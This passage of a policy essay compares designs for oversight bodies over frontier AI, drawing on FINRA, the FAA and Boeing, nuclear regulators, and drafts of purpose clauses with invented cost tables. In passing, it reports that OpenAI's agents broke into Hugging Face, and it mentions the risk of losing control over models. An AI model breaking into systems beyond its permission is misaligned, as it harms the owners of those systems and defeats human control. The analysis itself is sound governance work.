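The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Developers would not need a certificate before releasing a model. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency's power. One would require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. Another would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

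That last limit would protect developers from an arbitrary or politically motivated agency, but it would also shift the real decision to the evaluator. If the evaluator found no significant risk and the paperwork was in order, the agency could not act, even if its own experts disagreed. The agency's K would therefore matter much less than the evaluator's.

A tax-funded agency loses no fees by blocking a model, but political pressure could still bias it toward approval (a positive K) or against it (a negative K). A president who wants a national lead in AI may punish the agency for delays, and after an accident the public may punish it for approving models. An agency with a negative K might behave like the drug regulators Amodei complains about, which he says are too sceptical and typically take seven to eight years to approve a medicine.

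### Boeing and the FAA

The FAA's experience with Boeing shows how an agency with full legal power can lose control of the work done in its name. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it delegates much of this work. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing selected and paid employees who certified parts of Boeing's own aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 under pressure from Airbus, which was already selling a more fuel-efficient aircraft. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a reason to play down MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned, and key FAA officials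 did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It cited a 2016 survey by Boeing of its employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. These employees had the FAA's authority but depended on Boeing for their careers, and 39% of those who answered had perceived undue pressure.

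Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had warned pilots and was waiting for Boeing to fix the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after China and the European Union had done so. The FAA had the information and the power to act, and Boeing did not fund its budget, but the agency still gave Boeing time to make the repair.

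This does not discredit the agency model. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major crash, from 2009 to 2025, under the same agency, which delegated a good deal of its work. After the MAX inquiries, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited their managers from interfering with them.

An AI agency would be even more tempted to delegate, because developers employ so many of the experts. Anthropic's framework avoids Boeing's arrangement by requiring evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and it says the government would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. Lawmakers who adopt this model should also let the agency act on its own judgement. Otherwise it could be weaker than the FAA, which could at least ground an aircraft when it lost confidence in the manufacturer.

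### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that the American government would supervise, with most of its funding probably coming from industry. He argues that the body needs a lot of money to hire excellent researchers and run large tests. It would decide which benchmark scores make a model "frontier-class", test those models and, if the danger became serious enough, coordinate a slowdown among developers. At first it would write its tests in consultation with the laboratories, but later it would develop secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

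The board Hassabis proposes would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He said in an interview that most members should be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He wants winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to serve with people from industry and government. He does not say in his text who would choose them. An expert chosen by the developers may be less independent than one chosen by a public agency, even if both have won the same prizes.

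At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass the tests to sell their models in the United States. Hassabis sets no deadline for that step and does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs a non-profit AI safety laboratory, objected to this part of the plan. He understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory, as well as independent audits of whether companies had met the standards (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

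Bengio's objection is strong. During the voluntary period, the body needs developers to submit models so that it can show its tests work. But a developer that dislikes a result can stop submitting them, so harsh findings may reduce the participation the body needs.

The American electricity industry shows how long a voluntary stage can last. In 1968, after a large blackout, power companies set up a body to coordinate grid reliability, with voluntary standards. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had broken some of those standards. In 2005 Congress passed a law to make compliance compulsory, and the first standards under it took effect in 2007, almost forty years after the body's creation. A law that set up an AI standards body could avoid such a delay by fixing a date on which submission becomes compulsory unless Congress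 votes otherwise.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation, but American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 individual brokers, and charges the firms fees that depend on their income, staff and trading.

FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. The member firms elect some of the industry governors, and the board appoints the public ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officials.

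American courts may also limit how far a private body can act alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but a private AI body that tried to keep a developer out of the market would probably face the same challenge. A law could deal with this by giving the final decision to a government agency.

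Critics accuse FINRA of being soft on the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said FINRA favours brokerages over small investors, and that whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

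FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", which warns investors and can force a firm to set money aside. It labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG based its count on public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

FINRA has a partial defence. Its rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, so a year without labels does not prove that nothing happened. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some reason to find fault. FINRA can also point to its largest penalty ever, in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million. But the fine was $57 million of that, or about three weeks of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year, which rather supports Bennett's point.

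A public majority does not guarantee independence either. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, mention a concern about "composition drift". Public members of a board can acquire new conflicts of interest over time, so the board may move towards the industry even if the numbers of public and industry seats stay the same.

### Why a few developers are harder to oversee than thousands of brokers

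FINRA could absorb the loss of almost any one member's fees, but an AI body with five members could not. Suppose a body values its yearly income at 300 units in the blocking-threshold model, and a blocked developer would certainly stop paying. The harm, H, is again 1,000, and the benefit of early release, B, is 20. These numbers, like the equal fees in the table, are invented.

| Members paying equal fees | Loss if one leaves (K) | Blocking threshold |
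|---|---|---|
| 3,000, free to leave | 0.1 | 2.01% |
| 5, free to leave | 60 | 8% |
| 5, required to pay | 0 | 2% |

If its five members could leave, the body would allow a release with a 7% chance of serious harm. Compulsory fees remove the K that comes from members leaving, so the law requiring brokers to join FINRA matters more than who sits on its board. Five developers could still agree more easily than 3,000 brokers on what to ask of the regulator.

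Expulsion would also be a much weaker threat. If FINRA expels a broker, customers can move to another one. Expelling one of a handful of frontier developers might remove a fifth of the country's most advanced AI industry and a supplier to its armed forces, so the government would probably try to prevent it.

FINRA also learns from frequent, fairly small harms. Customers complain, arbitrators rule on the complaints, and a firm with an unusual number of them stands out among thousands of others. A frontier AI body would see only a few releases a year, each with different capabilities. The most serious accident might have no precedent, so the body could not wait for complaints and then order compensation.

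An AI oversight body's findings would also be more dangerous than FINRA's. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would quickly produce such information and become a target for foreign spies. Intelligence agencies would then have a good reason to get involved, and the body could end up independent of developers but under the agencies' influence.

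### Separating standards, equipment and testing

Nguyen and colleagues do not reject the FINRA model, but they think its success would depend on how well it handled five problems: independence, national security, legitimacy at home and abroad, access and talent, and the immature science of measurement. Their main remedy is to divide the work among organisations with different funders.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use, but not for deciding what counts as safe or properly tested. They would have institutions with a record of working in the public interest carry out the tests. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. They would also tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access to models.

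This seems better than relying on who sits on a board, because a developer that withdrew its money would shrink the equipment budget but could not punish the people who set the standard. The plan is less convincing on independence from government, since RAND gets much of its income from federal agencies, and a test result that embarrassed the Defense Department could cost RAND some of that income.

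One proposal addresses the national security problem by setting three levels of disclosure before testing begins. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go to the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. Without such a rule, officials could classify an inconvenient result after seeing it. The proposal would also give seats to allied governments and public-interest groups, because other countries will be reluctant to accept the verdict of a body that American companies fund. Since models change between tests, the body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's results on one day.

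### The Treasury's plan

Days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. It would create an independent AI regulator that reports to the SEC, and give both AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would require, or how the SEC would supervise it.

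Officials wanted the plan to give AI companies more certainty as well as improve safety. The companies had complained about improvised government restrictions on their models in June. Officials worked faster after a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, set off a fall in AI-related shares. A body that politicians create partly to reassure investors may find it hard to stop a release later, because doing so would frighten investors.

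Kahn goes too far in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. The federal commodities regulator supervises a similar body for futures traders, and the federal energy regulator supervises the one that sets standards for the electricity grid. Congress created the legal basis for both, so it could put an AI body under an agency with more computing expertise than the SEC. Congress would need to pass a new law in any case to compel developers to join, because securities law does not require them to belong to such a body.

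The SEC's independence is also in doubt. In November Trump announced that the agency would soon require the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Business Times' *US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding requirement would normally need a formal rule-making process, and the SEC gave no immediate details. The change in wording is trivial, but a president who announces a supposedly independent agency's requirements on terminology may also announce its requirements for AI models.

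The plan for a FINRA for AI was still only a proposal on 2 December, when *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) listed it among the ideas that policymakers and commentators had "floated". Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer Congress to create a new expert agency, because regulators keep stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology.

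Bessent later spoke about other AI questions. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that in September he told a House committee that AI companies should be liable for what they build. On 22 November he partly blamed a fall in share prices on Democrats who wanted to slow the building of AI infrastructure, according to the transcript in CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). Liability and oversight are compatible, but a Treasury secretary has to worry about markets, so the Treasury is a doubtful place for an oversight body that may need to upset them.

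Congress had not settled the matter before the midterm elections either. In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman said he had expected lawmakers to pass a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but they had not. A few days later Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that several serious safety proposals were taking shape in Congress. He urged lawmakers to act before they adjourned and said that OpenAI would work on voluntary industry standards with or without government support.

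OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since gone ahead with their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without a federal supervisor. Federal supervision gives a self-regulator some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to brokers' commissions the exchange had fixed under SEC supervision. The new authority could not count on that protection if it tried to coordinate a slowdown.

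### Altman's international forum

At the G7 summit in June, Altman suggested an American-led forum, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. He set out the idea in the Financial Times two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his hope that it could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Government representatives, independent experts and others would set standards and analyse the capabilities and risks of models. In return for adopting the standards, countries would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026).

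This resembles the bargain behind nuclear inspections, in which countries accept inspectors and may share in peaceful nuclear technology. But offering access works better for controlling the countries that use AI than the companies that build it, because the developers own the models that the forum would offer its members. If the forum blocked a model, its members would lose the access they had joined to get, and they might blame the forum. The forum's K would therefore be high even if no developer paid it anything.

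The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, but lets the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers choose what to open. An AI forum led by the United States could have a similar gap if the countries where frontier developers are based decided how much inspection to accept.

Inspection would also be harder. The IAEA's inspectors can measure uranium and visit enrichment plants, but developers train AI models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE points out. The G7 discussion produced an even weaker model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board coordinates financial rules among large economies, but its recommendations have no legal force until countries adopt them.

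OpenAI's position goes beyond Altman's forum, since the company also published a plan for American regulation and Lehane now calls for compulsory national rules. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in the company's plan could not block a release. Lehane wants governments to set shared criteria for when development should slow or stop, but he does not name a body that could order a developer to do so.

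Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, accepts that Altman's forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but she argues for a global agency because she thinks AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the American government opposed a global regulator at the United Nations Security Council in September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted countries to build their own institutions and share good practice. A global agency with power over American developers is therefore unlikely in the near future.

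### The limit of a national body

Without such an agency, national bodies and the European Union will do most of the work. A national body can bind companies in its territory and those that need its market, but few others. Hassabis wants his rules to cover frontier models from any country, including open ones, if developers release them in the United States, which could give the body influence abroad. Kahn notes that many countries already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions, and AI developers might likewise follow American standards everywhere.

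The threat of losing the American market would not influence a developer that has no customers there, or a foreign government that builds a model for its own army. It would also do little to control open models, because people can copy the parameters once a developer abroad has published them. If strict American rules kept the best models away from other countries, those countries would have more reason to turn to Chinese ones.

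A rule that applies only to sales also misses models that a company keeps for itself. A developer could use an untested model to automate its own research for months and submit it only when ready to sell it. Anthropic's framework partly covers this by requiring risk reports to include internally used models that are substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers. A country that is home to frontier developers can enforce such a duty, but one that only buys their models has to bargain for the same information.

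## Writing the mandate

A law or charter that creates an oversight body has to state the body's purpose. Officials, ministers and courts will return to this clause whenever releasing an AI system more safely conflicts with releasing it sooner. Its drafters have to decide whether one body should both promote the AI industry and police it. The arguments for combining the roles are that people who promote a technology often understand it well, and that a body that knows what companies need may write more workable rules. The main objection is that promotion tends to crowd out safety, even when the body's staff want both.

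### Why promotion tends to win

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, so teachers spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about the unmeasured task may do best to pay a fixed wage, even though test scores are easy to reward. Alternatively, the employer can give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

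Eric Biber, a legal scholar, applied this reasoning to government agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency with several goals will systematically neglect those that are hard to measure and that conflict with its main goal. Legislators, ministers and journalists reward an agency for results they can see. They can see growth in figures for investment, jobs and approvals, but safety consists largely of accidents that did not happen, and nobody can count those or prove that the agency prevented them.

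A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a body has 100 staff, of whom x work on promotion and y on safety. Each task has diminishing returns, so the results are √x and √y, and the public values both results equally. Outsiders give the body a units of credit for each unit of promotion and b units for each unit of safety. The body gets the most credit when

x / y = (a / b)²

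If outsiders notice promotion and safety results equally, the body puts 50 people on each task. If promotion earns three times as much credit, the body puts 90 people on promotion and 10 on safety, and its safety results fall by 55%. This shift can happen even if nobody in the body takes a bribe or expects a job in the industry.

A duty to promote also affects individual decisions. It raises K, the body's own loss from blocking a release, because each time the body blocks one, it fails at one of its purposes.

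The argument depends on the two goals competing, which they do in the weeks before a release, when a developer wants the model out and an evaluator wants more time. An oversight body makes most of its difficult decisions in those weeks. The goals sometimes support each other, as in aviation, where fewer crashes make people more willing to fly, and AI may well be similar over ten years.

### Three agencies that governments split

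From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and regulate their safety. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development, also controlled much of the safety research. He moved money from safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to the breeder, a new type of reactor that the commission was eager to build. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the simulated core. At public hearings over the next two years, researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its criteria for emergency cooling.

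Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive, but after the 1973 oil crisis President Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on energy research. The NRC kept many of the old staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

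The Minerals Management Service leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission that investigated it concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency. Former directors acknowledged that royalty questions had taken up most of their time, at the expense of safety oversight. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this, because royalties are easier to measure than avoided blowouts. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

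The Interior Department divided the agency into three, for leasing, safety and revenue. Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, doubts that combining these roles caused the disaster. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, he points out that the revenue and offshore divisions already worked largely apart, and that Congress and successive presidents had wanted more offshore oil. His objection is serious, because a split cannot protect a safety agency from politicians who want production. The split alone was also not enough to improve safety oversight. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

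Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the operator, Tepco. Regulators and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached ground level at the plant could cut off all its electricity, but the regulators did not make Tepco prepare for one. Regulators had earlier decided that operators did not need to plan for a long power failure, and then asked the operators to write the justification for that decision.

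In 2012 Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first formal refusal, and it came while the government wanted more reactors running, so it is better evidence of independence than any clause in the law that created the authority.

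These three cases cannot prove that combined mandates cause accidents. Two of them are famous because of a disaster, and combined agencies that never had one attract no inquiries. Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) partly addresses this problem by comparing a wider set of American regulators. Those with other tasks scored worse on average in government assessments than those that only regulated. He also warns that separating related tasks can make them harder to coordinate.

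Removing promotion from a mandate does not guarantee good oversight. After a fatal ValuJet crash in 1996, Congress took promotion of air travel out of the Federal Aviation Administration's main duties. The agency's failures in overseeing the Boeing 737 MAX came after that change. Separating promotion from oversight is a useful protection, but it will do little if the body still depends on the industry or its political allies in other ways.

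### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the cost of caution

The NRC shows the risk of a mandate for safety alone. Critics such as the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, say the agency made reactors needlessly slow and expensive to build. People blame the NRC for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody builds, so its K is negative. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million on its first design and the application to certify it. It applied at the end of 2016, and the certification took effect in early 2023.

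Delay can also lead to deaths. A utility that does not build a reactor may burn coal or gas instead, and air pollution from those fuels kills people. A nuclear regulator that looks only at radiation will not count those deaths, so a safety-only mandate can make the public less safe overall.

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, with a Senate vote of 88 to 2. The law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commission approved a new statement that refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

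President Trump went further with an executive order in May 2025. It told the commission to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm. The order also set a national goal of increasing nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. By the multitask argument, this goal may matter most, because gigawatts are easy to count and officials will find it much easier to show progress on capacity than on preventing accidents.

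Defenders of the NRC reply that it was not the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors, but utilities completed only two of them, at Vogtle in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Two more, in South Carolina, had cost about $9 billion when their owners abandoned them in 2017. Cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand had made most of the others unattractive. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the change of mission would push the NRC towards enforcing only the bare minimum of safety.

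The licensing record supports the defenders, because those reactors were stopped despite having the regulator's approval. Research on costs is less clear. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 study that most of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Critics can attribute part of that work to the NRC's demands, while defenders can blame incomplete designs and poor management.

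The ADVANCE Act's wording is closer to a sensible correction than the executive order's. A regulator can avoid imposing unnecessary limits without taking responsibility for how many reactors the country builds. Likewise, an AI oversight body could consider the benefits of a timely release without taking responsibility for the industry's growth.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the American government gave two tasks to the Super Intelligence Force, a new temporary task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

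The Force's charter requires it to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. This wording covers capture that keeps out newcomers, but not capture that makes it too easy for large developers to get their models approved.

The Force must write a report on the risks of AI, including threats to civil liberties and cybersecurity, and on the effects of excessive regulation. It must also review how laboratories report security breaches to the government, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's reporting. Under the charter, the laboratories are ultimately responsible for the risks of their models.

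Clayton's account of the president's request also has two parts. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, he told the Wall Street Journal that the group should ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first. He sees no conflict between these aims. In the interview that Arab News quotes, he argued that being second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to address.

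If Clayton is right, the multitask argument is much weaker, because work on one goal would also advance the other. His reasoning is fairly convincing for attacks by a foreign government with better AI, but much less so for accidents with American models. Being among the world's leaders in AI did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Scott Kupor, one of the Force's three vice chairs, told Curi (2026), for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the president's instructions were to avoid creating a bottleneck for innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. His account suggests that speed would take priority. Members disagree about how much oversight the instructions allow. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while Emil Michael of the Pentagon and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the Force,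 worry that rules will slow developers down.

Kupor has also promised independent checks. "We’re not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He thinks outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and enforce the law. In the same interview, he opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that adversaries would carry on.

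The Force's first decisions do not simply favour industry. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a study of risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other technologies with military uses, and the risk of losing control over models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a study and a warning demand little of the Force. Recommending a power to block releases, which some of its own members oppose, would be a harder test.

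The Force cannot block a release, so its influence will come mainly through its report to the president. If the 120 days run from the first meeting, the report is due on 12 February 2027, although Wiles can extend the Force's work or move it to another agency. By then companies may already have arranged much of their own supervision. Signatories of September's voluntary White House accord have promised to have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If the Force found the accord too weak, it would then have to recommend replacing an existing arrangement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord defers the possibility of turning its promises into law.

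Some Democrats object that the arrangement is too fragile. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A president can rewrite a task force's purposes at any time, but would need a vote in both houses to change a purpose clause in a statute.

Other parts of the American government pair the same goals. A June executive order in the Federal Register (2026) made it national policy "to promote AI innovation and security" by working with companies. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate investigations and recommend enforcement priorities. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*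 (2026). Prosecutors may therefore have to consider charging a company while colleagues on the same task force advise on how to help its industry grow.

### The British duty to consider growth

British law has a milder formula. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" and to consider whether an intervention is necessary and proportionate. The duty came into force in 2017 and applies to more than 50 regulators. In 2024 the government extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the online safety law, which covers some AI chatbots.

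A regulator that must have regard to growth has to consider it but can still decide against it. Under official guidance, the duty does not override a regulator's protective purposes or excuse companies that break the rules. The duty is therefore much weaker than a duty to promote an industry, but it can still strengthen political pressure. In December 2024, ministers wrote to major regulators asking what they would do to increase growth, and a regulator with a statutory growth duty cannot easily reply that growth is outside its remit.

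Britain has no regulator for frontier models, and the growth duty does not apply to the AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory functions. Ministers can extend the duty by secondary legislation, which gets less parliamentary scrutiny than a new act. If Britain creates a frontier regulator, its founding law should therefore state whether the duty applies. Governments can also signal new priorities without changing any legal duty, as Britain and the United States did in 2025 when they renamed their testing institutes.

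Even a secondary goal can gain importance if it is the one a regulator must regularly show progress on. Since 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority have had a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness. They pursue it only while advancing their main purposes, so in theory protection comes first. But they had to publish reports on the growth objective, and in 2025 a House of Lords committee criticised their aversion to risk.

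### Three versions of a purpose clause

The clauses below are invented drafts for a body, called the Authority, that can delay the release of a frontier model.

- **Clause A, promotion and safety:** "The Authority shall promote the development and use of frontier AI and protect the public from serious harm."
- **Clause B, safety only:** "The Authority shall protect the public from serious harm caused by frontier AI."
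- **Clause C, safety with a duty to count the cost of delay:** "The Authority shall protect the public from serious harm caused by frontier AI. Before it imposes or extends a delay, it shall publish an estimate of the benefits that the public would lose. It shall not impose or extend a delay if that loss clearly exceeds the harm it expects to prevent. It shall not count a developer's revenue or market share as a public benefit."

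Suppose evaluators find that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If the developer releases the model now, the chance of serious harm is 2%. A six-week repair would reduce it to 0.5%, and six months of further work would reduce it to 0.3%. The size of the harm, H, is 1,000, as in the blocking-threshold model. The public would lose 10 in benefits from the six-week delay and 40 from the six-month delay.

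Under clause A, the Authority counts each lost benefit twice, once as a loss to the public and once as a failure in its own duty to promote AI. Under clause B, it counts only harm. Under clause C, it counts harm and lost benefits once each. Under every clause, it chooses the option with the lowest total.

| Decision | Expected harm | Public benefit lost | Total under A | Total under B | Total under C |
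|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 0 | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| Delay six weeks | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 | **15** |
| Delay six months | 3 | 40 | 83 | **3** | 43 |

The Authority would release the model now under clause A, delay it for six months under clause B, and delay it for six weeks under clause C. The totals under clause C are also the public's actual losses, so clause B leads to the worst result here, a loss of 43. This ranking depends on the numbers. If H were 10,000, the public would lose 200 from an immediate release and only 70 from a six-month delay, and even a body with clause A would wait six weeks. The wording therefore matters most when the possible harm is serious but not overwhelming.

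Clause C has a weakness that the multitask argument predicts. Developers can give precise figures for the customers and projects a delay affects, but the estimate of harm will be vague. If officials give more weight to precise figures, clause C will gradually turn into clause A. The word "clearly" gives some protection. Suppose the six-week repair removes three-quarters of the risk, but honest estimates of the initial risk run from 1% to 4%. The delay is worth its cost if the initial risk is above about 1.3%. Most of the range is above that, so nobody could show that the cost clearly exceeded the harm, and the Authority could wait for the repair.

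Drafters may want to add other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. These purposes can conflict even though none of them is to promote AI companies. A small developer's release might increase both competition and risk, so the law would have to state which purpose comes first. Otherwise, officials could excuse weak testing by pointing to progress on market shares, which are easy to measure.

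A national lead in AI is harder to classify. Clause C allows the Authority to count a lead as a public benefit if it would make people safer. But the Authority would be a poor judge of military competition, and almost any release could be justified by citing competition with China. It would be better to let the ministry responsible for growth or defence submit its own estimate of the harm a delay would do. The Authority should have to publish a reply, with secret details removed, but should not have to accept the estimate. This would let the ministry argue openly for speed while leaving the decision to the Authority.

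## Setting review timetables and the power to delay a release

If a developer chooses the date by which an oversight body must decide, the developer's release schedule limits how much the body can find out. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, define a deadline as a target time for a decision and a penalty on the agency for missing it. Legislators often use deadlines because they know too little to dictate what an expert agency should decide. They can still regulate how or when it decides, as Gersen and O'Connell (2008) explain in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*.

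### How a deadline affects a decision

The effect of a review deadline depends on when the review period starts, who can pause it, and whether a company may go ahead if the agency misses the deadline. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly for over a year, until doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

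Kelsey succeeded because she could restart the review period and was willing to keep annoying the company. A less stubborn official could have let thalidomide onto the market by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval.

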